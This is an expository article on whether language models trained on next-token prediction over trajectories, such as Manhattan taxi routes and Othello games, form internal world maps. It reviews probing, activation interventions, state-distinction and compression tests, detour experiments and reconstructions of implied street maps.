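# Whether next-token training on trajectories gives language models an internal map of the world

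## What would count as an internal map?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each item that might come next. The tokens are usually pieces of words, but they can also be the moves of a game or the turns of a taxi ride. Since the early 2020s, researchers have trained some language models only on records of such moves or turns. They want to find out whether a network that only predicts the next step of many journeys learns a map of the place where the journeys happened, or whether it relies on memorized steps and rules of thumb. The answer bears on a wider dispute about whether language models merely imitate their training text. It also matters in practice, because a model with a usable map has some chance of handling a journey unlike any in its training data.

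A trajectory is a recorded path through an environment, written as a sequence of places or moves. An internal map is information inside a model about which places exist and which moves connect them, in a form the model uses. Most of the disagreement comes from the requirement that the model use this information.

### Models, streets and routes

Next-token training goes through each trajectory one position at a time. At every position the model assigns probabilities to all the tokens, and the training procedure compares them with the token that really followed. For a trajectory $u_1,\dots,u_N$ the penalty, or loss, is

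$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\log p(u_{n+1}\mid u_1,\dots,u_n),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to what happened. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix how it computes, in the direction that lowers the loss. No street appears in the formula. A model that gives a legal but rare turn almost no probability loses very little by it on average.

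The models in question are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the layers as reading from and writing to one shared channel, the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, each layer computes

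$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

The attention part (Attn) carries information between positions, so the vector at the tenth token can draw on the nine before it. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position separately and often stores facts. Both parts add their output to the stream, so later layers can still use what earlier layers wrote. The model computes these vectors, called activations, afresh for every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A graph learned in training must therefore be stored in the weights, while one described only in the prompt exists only in the activations.

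A graph is a set of places and the connections between them. Here is a town with six intersections and six two-way streets:

```
A --- B --- C
|     |
D --- E --- F
```

C and F face each other, but no street joins them. An adjacency matrix records the same information as a table, with a 1 wherever a street leads directly from the row's place to the column's place. The row for B has a 1 under A, C and E. A reachability matrix has a 1 wherever the column's place can be reached from the row's place in any number of steps. In this town every entry is 1, though one-way streets could change that.

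Researchers write routes through such a graph in two ways. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses place names, giving the origin, the target, then every place on the path, so the trip from A to F becomes "A F A B E F". *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses turns, so the same trip becomes "A F east south east". With place names, the latest token is the current location, and Wang and colleagues point out that the next step depends only on that location and the target. With turns, the sequence gives the taxi's location only at the start, so the model has to work out the current location from the origin and every move since. Correct turns are therefore evidence that the model can track location, which correct place names don't require.

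### Three accounts of the same success

A model trained on trips through the town might complete almost all of them legally without having a map. It may use transition memorisation, storing which step followed which without combining the steps into anything larger. It may rely on partial rules of thumb, such as heading towards the goal and, when that fails, taking whatever turn is common. Or it may have a map, in which case it also needs localisation (tracking where the taxi is on the map) and route choice (picking a legal move that leads to the goal). *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), a study of a model trained on Manhattan routes, treats these as separate capacities. That seems right, since a traveller with a perfect map can still be mistaken about which corner he is standing on.

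A trip from A to E that occurs in the training data can't distinguish the three accounts. The memoriser repeats a stored route. The rule-follower goes east or south because E lies to the south-east, and one more obvious move then finishes the trip. The map-user does the same.

The next test is a trip from C to F, a pair that never occurred in training. The map-user goes west, then south, then east. The rule-follower tries to go due south, but there is no street that way. If it goes west to B instead, the rule favours east and south equally, although east leads back to C. A store of bare transitions records that B can lead to A, C or E, but gives no reason to prefer one. If the store also records the target of each trip, and some training trip to F passed through B, it will supply the right continuation without a map. New pairs of endpoints are therefore a weaker test than they sound, especially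 when place names reveal locations.

A test with a forced detour is harder to pass by luck. The taxi sets out from A for E and goes east to B. The model's next move is south, but the experimenter replaces it with another legal move, east, which takes the taxi to C. A memoriser that has learned to follow "east" with "south" on trips to E will now try to take a street that doesn't exist. The rule-follower may also choose south, because the goal is to its south-west. Only the map-user can use the street layout to choose west and then south.

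The last test compares histories. From A, "east, south" and "south, east" both end at E. The town is a finite automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for which moves each state allows and where each move leads, so the same continuations are legal after either route. A memoriser may treat the routes differently, for instance because one was more frequent in training. A rule-follower that keeps a running tally of its bearing could pass, so the test must also check whether the model distinguishes routes that end in different states. The only legal move at both C and F is west, so a model that confused the two corners would make no mistake on its next move. The error would show one step later, because "west, south" is possible from C but not from F. Vafa and colleagues distrust the usual score, the share of predicted next moves that are legal, because two states may differ only in what they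 allow several moves ahead.

Good performance on such tests can rule out a crude memoriser fairly convincingly, but failure is much harder to interpret. A model whose route includes the missing street may have no map, or it may have a good map but track its position incorrectly. It may also use a map for some predictions and rules of thumb for the rest. Researchers have to look at the model's internal activity to tell these possibilities apart.

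### Reading a location and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that estimates a quantity from the model's internal activity. To build one for the town, a researcher runs the model on many trips, records the residual-stream vector $h$ at some layer after each move, and fits a function such as $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$ that outputs a probability for each of the six corners. If the probe predicts the right corner on trips not used to fit it, the location is decodable at that layer.

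Decoding the location with a probe means little unless the probe is weak. A powerful probe might work out the location itself from a vector that only listed the origin and the turns so far. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and a comparison with probes trained on random representations.

Even a weak and accurate probe does not show that the model uses the location. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a simple counterexample in which one part of the activity contains the location and the later layers read only from the other part. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports something similar in experiments on synthetic data, where probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise. Networks pick up such information incidentally, and those with less capacity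 seem to pick up less of it.

An intervention addresses the gap by changing the activity and watching the output. One kind erases. If $w$ is the direction in which a probe finds some property, the experimenter replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

which removes the component along $w$, and checks whether performance drops. A drop suggests that the property mattered, provided the erasure did not damage something else on the way. No drop settles little, because the model may carry a second copy. The other kind substitutes. A taxi at B bound for E should go south, and a taxi at D bound for E should go east. The experimenter takes the model's activity at B, removes the part that encodes B and puts in the part that encodes D. If the prediction swings from south to east, and an equally large edit in a random direction has no such effect, the encoded location is steering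 the choice of move. East is also legal at B, so an edit that simply broke the model's grasp of legal moves would not explain the result so neatly.

### Correspondence, use and a formal definition

Philosophers of mind met the same difficulty in asking when a brain state represents something. Some accounts start with structural correspondence, which means that internal items can be paired with external ones so that both sets have the same pattern of relations. For the town, six internal vectors, one for each corner, would qualify if some relation held between two vectors exactly when a street joined their corners.

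Correspondence alone is a weak requirement, because with enough freedom in choosing the relation, almost any six things can stand in for the town. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argued that a correspondence must be used, and hence usable, before it can help to fix what a structure represents. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this second condition, exploitation, into two requirements. First, later processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relations. The relative hue of neurons might happen to mirror something outside the brain, but it would not meet this requirement because nothing in the brain responds to it. Second, success at the task must depend on how well the internal structure matches the external one. A model whose layout wrongly joined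 C to F should fail on trips that call for that street and do well on others. The standard biological example is the rat's place cells, neurons that are each active at a particular location. Their connections mirror which locations adjoin, and several theories of route planning propose that the animal uses this to find short paths.

Williams also worries that a match between a model and the world may be a by-product of a match between the model and its data. This worry has some force for trajectories. Corners that occur together on many trips may acquire similar vectors, and since trips follow streets, the vectors will then resemble the street plan whether or not the model stores streets. The two explanations lead to different predictions about streets that few trips use. Next-token training also strengthens a model's tendency to produce probable continuations, so if the town closed a street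 and the training data stayed the same, the old route would still count as a success in training even though a driver could no longer follow it.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn these ideas into conditions that an experiment can check. Let $W$ be the world, here the town and the taxi's true position, and let $\alpha$ be the process that records it as input $X$. Cut the network at some layer into $f_1: X \to Z$, which produces the internal activity, and $f_2: Z \to Y$, which turns activity into predictions. Then $Z$ contains a world model $M$ if there are simple functions $\varphi_1: W \to M$ and $g: Z \to M$ with

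$$\varphi_1 = g\circ f_1\circ\alpha .$$

In plain terms, reading the location from the activity gives the same answer as looking at the taxi. The function $g$ is the probe. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. Routes written as place names fail at once if $M$ is the current location, which is the latest token. Turns can fail as well: on a perfectly regular grid the taxi's coordinates are those of the origin plus the sum of its moves, which is already a linear function of the input.
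- It is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output, so that the task did not simply demand it.
- It is *causal* if some varying aspect of the output, such as the next turn, depends on it. Formally, with $h$ picking out that aspect $A$ from $Y$, there is a function $\varphi_2: M \to A$ for which $h\circ f_2 = \varphi_2\circ g$.

In practice the equalities hold only approximately, and a loose fit is evidence of a world model that explains part of the behaviour.

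This definition concerns what is inside the model. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe and still contain no model of the game in this sense. Vafa and colleagues instead define recovery of a world by output alone, requiring the model to generate exactly the sequences that the world allows. The internal definition deliberately covers only the current state and leaves the effects of actions to later work. A model could therefore satisfy it at every corner of the town and still hold no information about where going south from B leads. Showing that a model has an internal map requires evidence about streets as well as places.

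### Othello-GPT

Earlier work on chess transcripts had inferred from a model's predicted moves that it was tracking the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined a model's internal activations instead. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they enclose. A transcript lists only the squares played so, as with routes written as turns, the state never appears in the data.

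After training on 20 million random legal games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and retrained the model. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. Linear probes for the contents of each square had error rates above 20% at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but when they were applied to an untrained network, it stayed above 25%.

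The researchers then altered the model's activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions reachable in play, the predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, against 2.68 without the edit. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The impossible positions are stronger evidence because no stored transcript contains them.

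Later work strengthened the finding but also complicated it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network represents the board linearly after all. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and found that the models learned similar features of the board. But closer study of the original network also found various brittle heuristics in its predictions, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite the network as an example of a model that mixes a representation of its world with rules of thumb.

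## Do routes from a model trained on taxi rides fit one street map?

Othello-GPT's rate of illegal moves hardly reveals that it uses rules of thumb. Vafa and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) wanted tests that could expose such weaknesses from a model's predictions alone. Their main test bed was Manhattan, where errors are easy to see because anyone can draw the street that an impossible turn would require.

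### Three sets of rides

The data come from a public record of New York taxi trips from the first three months of 2014. The record lists where each trip started and ended but not the route, so Vafa and colleagues supplied the routes themselves. They kept only the trips inside Manhattan, moved every pickup and dropoff to the nearest intersection, and placed them on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is one block in one direction. Each street has one of eight compass labels (north, northeast and so on), no intersection has two exits with the same label, and the median intersection has two exits. If a turn is legal only for cars arriving from one side, the graph splits the crossing into two intersections, so the current intersection always determines which turns are legal.

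They generated three training sets:

- *Shortest paths* joins the two ends of each taxi trip by the shortest route. It has 2.9 million routes and 120 million tokens.
- *Noisy shortest paths* adds a random traffic delay to every street before finding the shortest route, and does this for 50 different sets of delays. It has 31 million routes and 1.7 billion tokens.
- *Random walks* ignores the taxi trips. Each route starts at a random intersection and takes a random legal exit at every step, for a random number of steps between 3 and 100. The destination is wherever the walk happens to end. This set has 91 million routes and 4.7 billion tokens.

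Every sequence lists the origin, the destination, the compass moves and an end token. No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and test data, so a model cannot pass the test by replaying a whole memorized trip. It could still join fragments of several trips.

The researchers trained two transformers from scratch on each dataset, following the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The smaller had 12 layers and 89.3 million weights, and the larger had 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. For each dataset, the researchers analysed the model that predicted held-out routes better, which was the smaller one for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two datasets. The three taxi models therefore differ in size and quantity of data as well as in the kind of route, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

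All three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of endpoints they had never seen. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and 94% of the noisy model's routes were the shortest under one of the sets of delays. These results show that next-token training can produce a usable route planner for ordinary trips, but they don't show whether the routes fit one street map.

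### Why nearly perfect prediction is not nearly a map

To define recovering the map, Vafa and colleagues treat the city as a finite automaton $W$. Each state must include the destination as well as the current intersection, because the end token is legal only at the destination. That gives $4{,}580^2$ combinations plus a final state, or 20,976,401 states. Any illegal move leads to a dead state with no way out.

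Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from state $q$. Let $L^m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model $m$ can generate after a route $s$, meaning that every token in them gets some probability when its turn comes. The model recovers the automaton if

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q) \quad \text{for every state } q \text{ and every route } s \text{ that leads to } q.$$

A model meets this requirement on whole journeys if and only if its next-token predictions are exactly right, in the sense that $m(a \mid s) > 0$ precisely when the move $a$ is legal at $q$. One direction is immediate, since a single move is a continuation of length one. For the other, a continuation $a_1 a_2 \dots a_k$ is legal if $a_1$ is legal at $q$, $a_2$ is legal wherever $a_1$ leads, and so on. The model can generate it if each of these moves in turn gets positive probability. Exact prediction makes these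 conditions the same, so the model generates all the legal continuations and no others.

It is tempting to infer that a model with 99% of its next moves right has about 99% of the map. Vafa and colleagues refute this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and $n$ rows until the grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal choice. The state is the number of disks in each column. Now take a "model" that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7. With $n = 1000$ rows, and all combinations of column heights equally likely, the chance that no column is full is

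$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

The model's choice is legal on more than 99% of boards, and it holds no information about any of them.

Manhattan has a milder form of the same weakness. When Beckmann and colleagues sorted 4,516 of its intersections by their legal exits, they got only 104 groups. A model that tracked only which group the taxi was in could choose a legal turn every time without representing where the turn led.

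The remedy comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. In the smallest automaton for a given set of sequences, any two different states differ in at least one continuation, but the difference may lie many moves ahead. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal from both states the *interior*. The *boundary* is the set of shortest continuations that tell the states apart:

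$$\mathrm{MNB}^W(q_1,q_2) = \{a_1\dots a_k \in L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2) : a_1\dots a_j \in L^W(q_1)\cap L^W(q_2) \text{ for all } j<k\}.$$

In the six-corner town from the previous section, C and F allow the same first move, but "west, south" and "west, west, south" are legal only from C. If destinations are ignored, these two sequences are the whole boundary from C to F among continuations of up to three moves. The interior can be enormous in cumulative Connect-4, where Vafa and colleagues show two boards that a sequence of four moves can distinguish, although about $8.8\times10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. A test that samples ordinary continuations would almost never detect the difference between the boards.

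### Testing whether a model separates different states

A transformer gives every token at least a little probability, so the tests need a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted by the model if every token in it has a probability above $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For two routes $s_1$ and $s_2$, let $D_m$ be the set of continuations that the model accepts after the first route but not after the second. The shortest of these form the boundary according to the model, $B_m$. Let $D_W$ be the set of continuations that are really legal after the first route but not after the second, and $B_W$ the true boundary. Sequence distinction compares the two boundaries in two ways:

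$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W\cap D_m|}{|B_W|},$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B_m\cap D_W|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Suppose a model correctly accepts "west, south" after a route to C and rejects it after a route to F. It also accepts "west, west, south" after both routes, although that sequence is legal after only one, so it misses one of the two real differences and its recall is 1/2. It accepts "west, east" after the route to C but not after the route to F, although that sequence is legal after both. Only one of the model's two differences is real, so its precision is also 1/2.

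For Manhattan, the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs of different states and a random route to each state. They found the true boundary by checking all continuations of up to five moves. Computing the model's boundary exactly would require running the transformer on exponentially many sequences, so they estimated it from 30 sampled continuations.

### Testing whether a model merges routes to the same state

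Sequence compression applies the same idea to two routes that end in the same state. The true boundary is then empty, and every difference in the model's treatment of the two routes is an error. Take a grid of nine corners in which every street runs both ways:

```
7 --- 8 --- 9
|     |     |
4 --- 5 --- 6
|     |     |
1 --- 2 --- 3
```

A taxi sets out from 1 for 9. "East, north" takes it through 2 to 5, and "north, east" takes it through 4 to 5. The intersection and the destination are now the same, so exactly the same continuations are legal. Suppose the model predicts the next move as follows:

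| Next move from 5 | After "east, north" | After "north, east" |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| East | 0.54 | 0.005 |
| South | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| West | 0.02 | 0.02 |

After the first route, the model accepts "east, north, end", which is a valid way to finish. After the second, it rejects the same continuation because 0.005 is below the threshold. The model's boundary should be empty but contains this continuation, so its precision for this pair is 0. The usual test of next moves would miss this error, because the model's most probable move is legal in both cases (east after the first route, north after the second) and leads towards the goal.

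In the real test, the researchers pick a random state and length, then walk backwards from that state through the street graph twice to get two routes of that length. The equal length matters because no training route has more than about 100 moves, so the number of moves already made affects how soon a route is likely to finish. The researchers then sample 30 complete continuations of the first route and check every token in them after the second route. The pair fails if any token is at or below the threshold. Sampling can miss some disagreements, but any it finds are real, so the measured score is an upper limit.

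This makes the test very strict. Beckmann and colleagues re-ran it and found that for goals more than 30 moves away, the median continuation was over 80 moves long. Thirty continuations of that length give a pair about 2,400 chances to fail. If disagreements occurred independently at a rate of 3 in 10,000 tokens, around half of all pairs would fail. The test also favors the model trained on random walks, because the test routes come from random walks and look very little like shortest paths. A model that predicted the random-walk data perfectly would pass, because in those data the next move depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves made so far. For the other two models, most of the test routes are unlike anything in training.

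### The scores

The table shows the new scores alongside two older diagnostics: the share of top-ranked next moves that are legal, and the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the current intersection from the model's last layer. The final row gives the scores of a perfect map.

| Model | Next move legal | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
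| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 for next moves are rounded, and no model was perfect. The compression scores seem reproducible. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original code and got 0.10, 0.05 and 0.52, which are close to the published figures, although a preprint of the paper gives 0.19, 0.07 and 0.68.

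The new diagnostics show large differences between models that score almost the same on the older ones. The two models trained on shortest paths usually treat two routes to the same state as if they led to different states, and they miss at least three quarters of the real differences between states. Some of the low distinction scores may reflect the training data rather than a faulty map. A model trained only on efficient routes can be expected to give a legal move away from the goal a probability below 1%, and the test can't distinguish this from a failure to learn that the street exists. That low probability reduces recall when the move is part of a real difference between the two states, and it reduces precision when the move is legal from both states but leads towards the goal from only one.

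The random-walk model's results are much stranger. Its distinction scores are almost perfect, so within five moves it accepts nearly every distinguishing continuation after the right route and rejects it after the wrong one. It probably could not do this without a good deal of information about which streets surround each intersection. Yet it fails half of the compression pairs. Its compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues looked only one move past the end of the two routes, so the disagreements arise further along. That would be surprising if the model had simply taken the two routes to end at different places.

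The threshold also makes a large difference. In a smaller run with the random-walk model, the researchers tried four values:

| Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the loosest threshold, the model accepts so much that it no longer separates states. No threshold gives a perfect set of scores, so Vafa and colleagues read the results as stable. But the scores at 0.0001 suggest a model much closer to the true map than the headline figure of 0.50 does. Under other acceptance rules, such as counting only the model's few highest-ranked moves, every model still fell short of the true map and the random-walk model still scored best.

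A high compression score can mislead too. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller random-walk model scored 0.40 on compression after only 200 training updates, although fewer than 2% of its routes stayed on real streets. A model can give two routes the same continuations even when all of them are wrong, so the score is informative only for a model that already navigates reasonably well.

### Forced detours

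Vafa and colleagues used a detour test to see whether any of this matters to a passenger. They gave each model a new origin and destination and let it choose its top-ranked move at each step. With a fixed probability, they replaced that choice with another legal move, always ensuring that the taxi could still reach its destination within the 100-move limit. The replacement was any legal move in the random version and the legal move the model ranked lowest in the adversarial version. The table gives the share of rides that still ended in a valid route.

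| Chance of replacing each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random detours** | | | | | |
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| **Adversarial detours** | | | | | |
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
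| Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The standard errors reach 0.05, so only the large differences between cells are meaningful. The held-out shortest-path rides average just under 40 moves, so with a 1% chance of a forced move at each step, about a third of the rides contain at least one. About a third of the rides failed in the adversarial version, so a single forced move seems to have ruined nearly every ride in which it occurred. This is roughly how the memoriser and the rule-follower of the previous section would behave.

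The random-walk model, by contrast, still completed 93% of its rides when half of its moves were replaced by the ones it ranked least likely. It failed about half the time only when 75% were replaced. Neither a stored route nor a simple sense of direction would get a taxi through that many forced detours. Beckmann and colleagues re-ran the hardest setting on 10,000 pairs and found a success rate of 64%, compared with the published 51%. In their re-run, 26% of the rides included an illegal move and 11% stopped in the wrong place, so a detour ride can fail without using a street that doesn't exist.

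Popular accounts mostly left out this contrast, and they misdescribed the test. The test overrides 1% of the moves while every street stays open, and the model has to continue from wherever the forced move leaves the taxi. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that detours caused all the navigation models to fail, and quoted Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* also described a model whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. The 67% figure is for the shortest-path model alone (the published paper gives 69%). At the same rate of detours, the random-walk model lost no accuracy.

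### Drawing the map that the routes imply

The best-known result of the study is a picture. Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes from each model and tried to draw the street map on which those routes would make sense. They kept the real intersections in their real places, so that only the streets were in doubt. Their algorithm takes the routes one at a time and follows each from its origin. For every move:

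1. If the map drawn so far has an exit with the right compass label, the algorithm follows it.
2. If not, and the real city has such a street, the algorithm adds the real street and follows that.
3. If the real city has no such street either, the algorithm invents one. It tries every intersection within a set distance and picks the one from which the route can continue for the most moves before it needs another invented street or gets stuck.

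Three constraints keep the drawing readable. An intersection may have only one exit with a given label, it may have only a limited number of exits (four in one version, eight in another), and no invented street may span more than a set distance (half a mile or a mile). The algorithm gives up on a route if it needs a new exit from an intersection that is already full, or if the route doesn't end at its stated destination. Some sets of routes can't fit any such map. For example, if two routes from the same intersection both consist of "east" but have different stated destinations, a single eastward exit can't lead to both.

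The procedure draws only real streets when every route is valid, but it draws a tangle from the random-walk model's routes. Some streets are labeled "northwest" but run east, and others would need flyovers above the blocks in between. The algorithm failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes with the tighter limits and 1,323 with the looser ones, so by this procedure the routes do not fit one street map. However, the algorithm is greedy, meaning that it never revises a street once it has drawn it, so its failures don't prove that no map could fit more of the routes. False streets can also use up the exits that real ones need, which may be why so many more routes failed under the limit of four exits.

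The sampled routes were hard for the models. Vafa and colleagues chose origins and destinations at random from all pairs that a taxi can connect in under 100 moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that these endpoints were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the random-walk training data. The share of valid routes fell from above 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore drew a second set of maps from 50,000 routes per model, with endpoints distributed as in training. More than 95% of these routes were valid, but the remaining errors still produced false streets.

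Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the model has the right map but occasionally makes a mistake in writing down a route. As a control, they took valid routes and changed the label of one random move in 20% of them, matching the random-walk model's share of invalid routes. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the model's did.

This control is good evidence that the model's errors are not isolated slips, but it can't show whether they come from a wrong map or from losing track of the taxi's position. When someone changes one label in a valid route, the rest of the route still continues from the real next intersection. The new label will usually match no real street, since most intersections have exits in only a few of the eight directions. The algorithm then looks for the intersection from which the rest of the route works best, and the real next one allows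 it to run all the way to the destination. The typical false street in the control should therefore be a short one between neighbouring intersections, with the wrong direction label. If a model loses track of the taxi, its later moves may suit some other part of the city, and the algorithm has to add a longer street to connect the two. The control was also harsher than it needed to be. In the re-run by Beckmann and colleagues, the random-walk model reached its goal on 81% of rides and left the street graph on only 8.5%, so fewer than half of its invalid routes contained an impossible turn. The corrupted routes had more false moves than the model's and still gave a better map.

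### From a faulty route to a faulty map

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". They called the implied maps incoherent and attributed the detour failures to that incoherence. They argued that a model can plan impressive routes without a coherent world model, but that it will then be fragile on tasks slightly different from the one it learned. They also saw a danger for scientists who hope to learn about a domain from a model that predicts it well.

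This conclusion follows from the study's own definition of recovery, which requires the model's possible outputs to match the legal routes, and they don't. If a navigation tool gives a driver an impossible turn, the driver has the same problem whatever the cause. But readers took the result as a finding about the inside of the network. MIT described a model that gave near-perfect directions without having formed an accurate internal map. Quanta Magazine presented the study as evidence that language models learn "bags of heuristics", large collections of disconnected rules of thumb, and that this model had learned these instead of a consistent street plan.

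That further step assumes that a model with an accurate map would produce routes consistent with it. The assumption fails if the model loses track of the taxi. Suppose a model has every street of the six-corner town right, but on a long trip it represents the taxi as being at C when it is at F. It outputs west and then south, which would be correct from C. From F, the move west takes the taxi to E, which has no street to the south, so the reconstruction algorithm draws one. A model whose map contained that false street could have produced the same route.

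Beckmann and colleagues make this objection to the 2024 interpretation, and in 2026 they found an accurate map of Manhattan in the random-walk model's internal activity. The 2024 scores already gave some reason to doubt that interpretation. The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly, showed no disagreement one move after two routes had met, and recovered from most forced detours. A scrambled map would explain the model's impossible streets, but it would not easily explain these other results.

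## What is stored inside the taxi model, and why does it still go wrong?

Beckmann and colleagues studied the 48-layer, 1.5-billion-weight network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks and released. Without changing its weights, they recorded its activations on thousands of rides and searched those activations for information about the taxi's location and the streets. They then edited the activations to find out which parts the model used.

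### A direction for every intersection

At each layer, the model's residual stream holds a vector of 1,600 numbers for every token of a ride. Beckmann and colleagues took these vectors from many training rides, sorted them by the intersection where the taxi really was, and averaged each group. If $c_v$ is the average for intersection $v$ and $\bar c$ is the overall average, the direction for $v$ is the difference of means

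$$u_v = c_v - \bar c .$$

Visits to one corner differ in origin, destination and the number of moves so far. Averaging mostly cancels those differences, and subtracting $\bar c$ removes whatever all corners share. To decode the location from a new vector, the researchers pick the corner whose average is nearest. They fit no classifier, so the method is very unlikely to compute the taxi's position itself, as a powerful probe might.

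At layer 18, the nearest average was correct for 99.7% of 201,779 positions on held-out rides, compared with 98.1% for a trained linear probe. In another set of 6,000 rides, 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections visited were decoded correctly at least 90% of the time, and for the worst intersection the figure was 78%. These were ordinary rides, with endpoints like those in training.

The probe that Vafa and colleagues used had already decoded location with 99% accuracy. The new evidence concerns how the model uses the location and whether it also represents the streets.

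The directions also reflect geography. A linear function fitted on 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the other 20%, explaining 98.8% of the variation in each. The same method applied to an untrained copy of the network explained 53% and 47%. Those figures are surprisingly high, probably because rides through neighbouring intersections tend to share origins and destinations, so their averages look alike even in an untrained network. Training greatly improves the predictions, but Beckmann and colleagues do not show that the model uses the coordinates.

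### Moving the taxi by editing its activity

To test whether the model uses the decoded location, Beckmann and colleagues carried out a substitution of the kind described in the first section, which they call teleportation. They chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, each one move from the same goal but in different directions. The prompt contains an origin, the goal and one move that takes the taxi to $X$. At that move, and only at layer 11, the researchers change the vector $h$ to

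$$h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X .$$

The edit succeeds if the model's top-ranked next token is the move that leads from $T$ to the goal.

The edit succeeded in 93% of 200 trial scenes. The model never chose the target move without an edit, and it chose that move in 8% of scenes when the edit used the directions of random intersections. Beckmann and colleagues then tested all 24,877 scenes that the street graph allows, which cover 4,202 intersections. For 94.0% of those intersections, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes, and for 65.8% it worked in all of them. The average probability of the target move rose from 10% to 57%.

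This is good evidence that later layers use these directions as the taxi's location. However, the goal is always one move away, so the test doesn't show how the model plans a long route. Directions taken from the trained probe never got above 59%, although that probe decodes the location almost as well. A direction can therefore separate the corners well without being the one that the rest of the network uses.

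### Which streets exist and where they lead

To have a map, the model must also represent which exits each corner has and which corner each exit leads to, and these need separate tests.

To look for the exits, Beckmann and colleagues took the average vector of each intersection and passed it straight through the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. This shortcut, called the logit lens, gives the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped at that point. When they counted every move with a probability above 1% as legal, the layer-31 averages gave exactly the right set of exits for 99.4% of intersections. The model's vector for an intersection therefore contains its exits in a form that the output step can use directly. But many intersections have the same exits, so a network could pass this test without storing where any street goes.

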